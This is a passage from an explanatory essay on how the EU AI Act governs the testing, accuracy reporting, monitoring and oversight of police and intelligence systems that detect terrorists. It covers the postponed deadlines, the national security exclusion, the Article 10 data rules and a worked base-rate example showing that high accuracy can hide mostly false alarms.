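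The Act's testing duties apply only to systems that it classes as "high-risk", and they have not started yet. High-risk police systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the date to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that they postponed the date because the technical standards and the national arrangements for overseeing compliance were late.

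Systems already in use may have longer to comply. The transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* cover most older high-risk systems only under certain conditions. *AI Act update*, from the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use. A police force that starts using a detector in November 2027 might therefore run it for almost three years before the duties apply.

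### Which detectors count as high-risk

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. It covers areas including biometrics, law enforcement, and migration, asylum and border control, but Lewis Silkin points out that not every AI system in a listed area is high-risk.

A provider can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act allows this when, for example, the system only does a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a later assessment. This argument resembles McKendrick's defence of detectors as a first filter for human analysts. But the exception never applies to a listed system that profiles people, which roughly means automatically using personal data to assess someone's behaviour or characteristics. A police system that searches phone records for likely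 terrorists would profile people in this way.

Some systems for detecting dangerous people would be illegal in the EU however well they performed in tests. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It allows systems that support a person's assessment of a suspect when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Police therefore probably could not score a whole population for terrorism risk, but they could use software to help assess a suspect who had bought explosives. The word "solely" makes it debatable whether the ban covers systems that combine profiling with other evidence.

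Article 5 bans police from using face recognition on live footage of public places, with a few exceptions. One is a real threat of a terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable. Even then, police may use it only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for, and they generally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority. Whoever decides must consider how likely the system is to harm the people it scans, and how many it might harm. That seems hard to do without an estimate of the false-positive rate at that location, although the article doesn't explicitly require one.

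The testing duties are less likely to apply to the other two tasks. A model that forecasts attacks by district does not assess individuals, so neither the profiling rule nor the ban on predicting crime applies to it. The Act defines law enforcement as work done by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf, which would not normally include a platform removing extremist posts under its own rules. The definition probably also excludes a school that uses cameras to look for guns.

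### The exclusion for national security

The Act's largest gap concerns intelligence agencies. Article 2 excludes any system sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation sells or uses it. A European intelligence agency, or a company working only for that agency, could build its own version of SKYNET without any duty under the Act to test it.

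The Act excludes national security because it leaves that area to the member states. A national parliament could still require its agencies to test their detectors. But the EU's rules do not cover the search for unknown terrorists among millions of people, where reliable testing is hardest.

The boundary between law enforcement and national security is also unclear. Under the Act, law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, and a planned bombing threatens both public and national security. If a police force and an intelligence agency used the same detector to look for the same bomber, the police would have to comply with the Act and the agency might not. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a vendor that sells one product to both must still meet the Act's duties for police use.

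### Data that match the place of use

The European Commission's *Article 10* is the part of the Act that comes closest to addressing distribution shift. Training and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also take into account the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will operate.

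Suppose a company develops a face-recognition system for the cameras at one railway station. If all its images are frontal photographs taken in daylight, even a high score on a held-out sample of them should not satisfy Article 10. If it instead collects images from the station's own cameras by day and night, the law presumes under Article 42 that the system meets the requirement about the setting, because its training and test data reflect that setting. The presumption would apply even if the company chose its test images by splitting the collection at random.

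This is reasonable, but the list of settings does not mention time. An agency could argue that data from 2020 are no longer representative of 2028, but the article does not explicitly require testing on later data. Such testing can change the results considerably, as it did for the malware detectors.

The provider also has some control over which setting matters. The test data have to suit the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines by what the provider has written about the system, including its sales materials. A company that advertises a product for any camera in any light needs test data that cover all those conditions. It would need much less data if its instructions limited the product to well-lit entrances, but its customers would then have to follow those instructions.

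Article 10 also covers labels. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is close to requiring construct validity. A company that trained a detector on a watchlist would have to state that it was treating everyone on the list as a terrorist. An inspector could then at least question that assumption.

The requirements may be impossible to meet for targets as rare as new terrorists, because nobody can assemble a representative test set. Article 10 requires providers to identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance and to work out how to address them. On a strict reading, a company that cannot fill the gap should not sell the product. A company could instead argue that "sufficiently representative" means as representative as circumstances allow, and the article sets no numerical threshold that would settle the dispute.

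### Accuracy without a pass mark

The EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them or putting them into use. Under Article 9, they must choose their metrics and thresholds in advance, which makes it harder to report only the most flattering of many results. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life but sets no minimum. The provider must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use.

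A declared accuracy can be true and still tell a buyer very little. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past the station's cameras each day and that five of them are on a watchlist. The system finds four of the five and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

| | The system | A program that never flags anyone |
|---|---|---|
| People on the watchlist found | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| False alarms | 100 | 0 |
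| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.995% |
| Precision | 3.8% | – |

The useless program is more accurate because nearly everyone at the station is harmless. The company could truthfully declare 99.9% accuracy even though 100 of its 104 daily alarms were false. Article 15 refers to the "relevant" metrics without specifying which ones they are. A regulator could reasonably insist that they include precision at a realistic base rate.

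Article 13 should help a careful buyer more. It requires the instructions to describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. A company that knew its error rate was ten times higher at night would have to disclose this. A company that had never tested at night might say that it didn't know, but the duty also covers foreseeable circumstances, and these would include darkness.

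The robustness rules in Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act fit some failures in terrorism detection better than others. They cover faults in the system or its surroundings, and attacks in which outsiders exploit a weakness in the software. A man who wears patterned glasses designed to confuse face recognition would probably count as such an attacker. The rules less clearly cover a courier who stops carrying a phone, since he has found no flaw in the software and has only stopped producing the data it needs. The duty to prevent feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions more generally.

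### Real-world tests are optional

These articles do not require a trial in a working police station or airport. Under Article 9, testing "may" include real-world conditions. The original text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* likewise permits but does not require providers to run such tests.

The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60* summarises the main conditions for providers who choose to test a system in real-world use: they must submit a plan to the national authority, obtain its approval and register the test. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider can treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit answer. The plan has to describe where and when the test will take place and which population it will cover. A buyer would need the same details to judge whether the results apply elsewhere.

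*Article 61*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, also generally requires the people involved to give informed consent, which they can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason. This protects them from a system that may not work, but it can make the test less realistic. Volunteers who know about a camera may look towards it, and people who avoid cameras are unlikely to volunteer.

These rules give a company an incentive to test its detector on a stored collection of data, which avoids the plan, the approval, the registration and the search for volunteers. A collection from the intended setting may satisfy Article 10, but testing on it checks only the software and could miss problems like those in the Thai eye clinics.

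Companies can develop and test systems under an authority's supervision in regulatory sandboxes. Every member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A sandbox could make realistic tests easier, but using one is also voluntary.

### Monitoring after sale

The Act does require providers to keep checking a system once customers are using it. Under *Article 72*, they must actively collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. According to *Recital 155*, the aim is to let providers improve their systems and correct problems in good time. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin, to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans.

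Police forces do not have to give providers "sensitive operational data", meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. This could leave a provider unable to measure the errors that matter most. In the station example, the company could count 104 alarms a day but would need the police to tell it that 100 were false. A monthly total of false alarms would not normally endanger a prosecution, so police could probably share it. A cautious force might still refuse, and the provider would have little power to make it share the figure.

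Under Article 26, the force itself must monitor the system, make sure that any input data it controls are representative, and stop using the system if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. These duties matter because conditions can change while the software stays the same. The Act requires a new compliance assessment after a substantial change to the system, but a new type of camera lens or a change in how suspects behave would not necessarily count as one.

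Even complete monitoring data may not show which of two systems is better. Lin and colleagues give the example of California's reports on self-driving cars, which record how often companies' cars disengaged from automated driving during tests. People have used these reports to compare companies, although the companies tested on different routes and the state did not design the reports for comparison. Police data would have the same weakness. A force watching a quiet square would have fewer false alarms than one watching a football stadium, even with identical software.

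### Who checks the provider's work

For most high-risk police and border systems, the provider assesses its own compliance. Biometric systems can face outside scrutiny, depending on whether official standards exist and whether the provider has fully applied them:

| Type of detector | Does a vendor's held-out test suffice? | Who assesses compliance before use |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk police or border system without biometrics | Only if the data suit the setting of use | The provider |
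| Police face recognition | Only if the data suit the setting of use | The provider may do so if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise a public authority |
| Listed system that its provider considers not to be high-risk | The testing duties do not apply | The provider documents its own reasons |
| System used only for national security | The Act does not apply | Nobody, under the Act |

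The delay in writing standards may therefore be useful, because providers of police face recognition can't assess themselves if no suitable standards or official specifications exist when the duties begin. They would need an outside assessment, which covers their technical documentation and quality management. For the other police and border systems, the Commission can introduce outside assessment later if it finds that self-assessment does not prevent harm well enough.

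Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe who is likely to be affected and what could go wrong, and take account of the accuracy figures in the provider's instructions. But they don't have to measure the error rate themselves, and for similar uses they can rely on an earlier assessment, so a police force could complete the whole assessment using figures from another city.

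Under the strictest human-review rule, two trained people must normally confirm a match from a remote face-recognition system before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police and border authorities where lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate. Even then, police can't base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the software's output. The article does not require anyone to test whether the reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

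### Secrecy, speed and independent tests

An agency has good reasons not to publish everything about a detector. If terrorists learned that it missed most faces at night, they could travel at night. The EU's AI Act allows for this by putting police, migration and border systems in a section of the EU's register that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see.

Agencies can also argue that waiting for an assessment could lead to deaths. Article 46 lets a national authority approve a system temporarily, for exceptional reasons of public security, before the formal assessment is complete. In an emergency, police can start using a system first and request approval afterwards. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements before approving it. If the authority refuses, police must stop using the system and discard its outputs, but by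 then they may already have searched or arrested somebody.

The need for speed is a weaker argument against testing first when agencies buy a system years before they need it. A police force that expects to use face recognition after a bombing can test it at its main stations beforehand, and would know how far to trust it in the emergency.

Independent tests are valuable because providers have an interest in the result and may not question their own choices, such as the labels used for Epic's first sepsis model. But Lin and colleagues point out that the developer or operator often has the most complete data, and an outsider may be unable to run a meaningful test without their help.

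A test can be independent without being public. Inspectors with security clearance could run an agency's detector on data that the vendor had never seen, and report the details only to the agency and its overseers. They could still publish some of the results. Publishing how often the detector misses targets under particular conditions might help an attacker choose when and where to act, but publishing how many innocent people it flags each month would help him much less.
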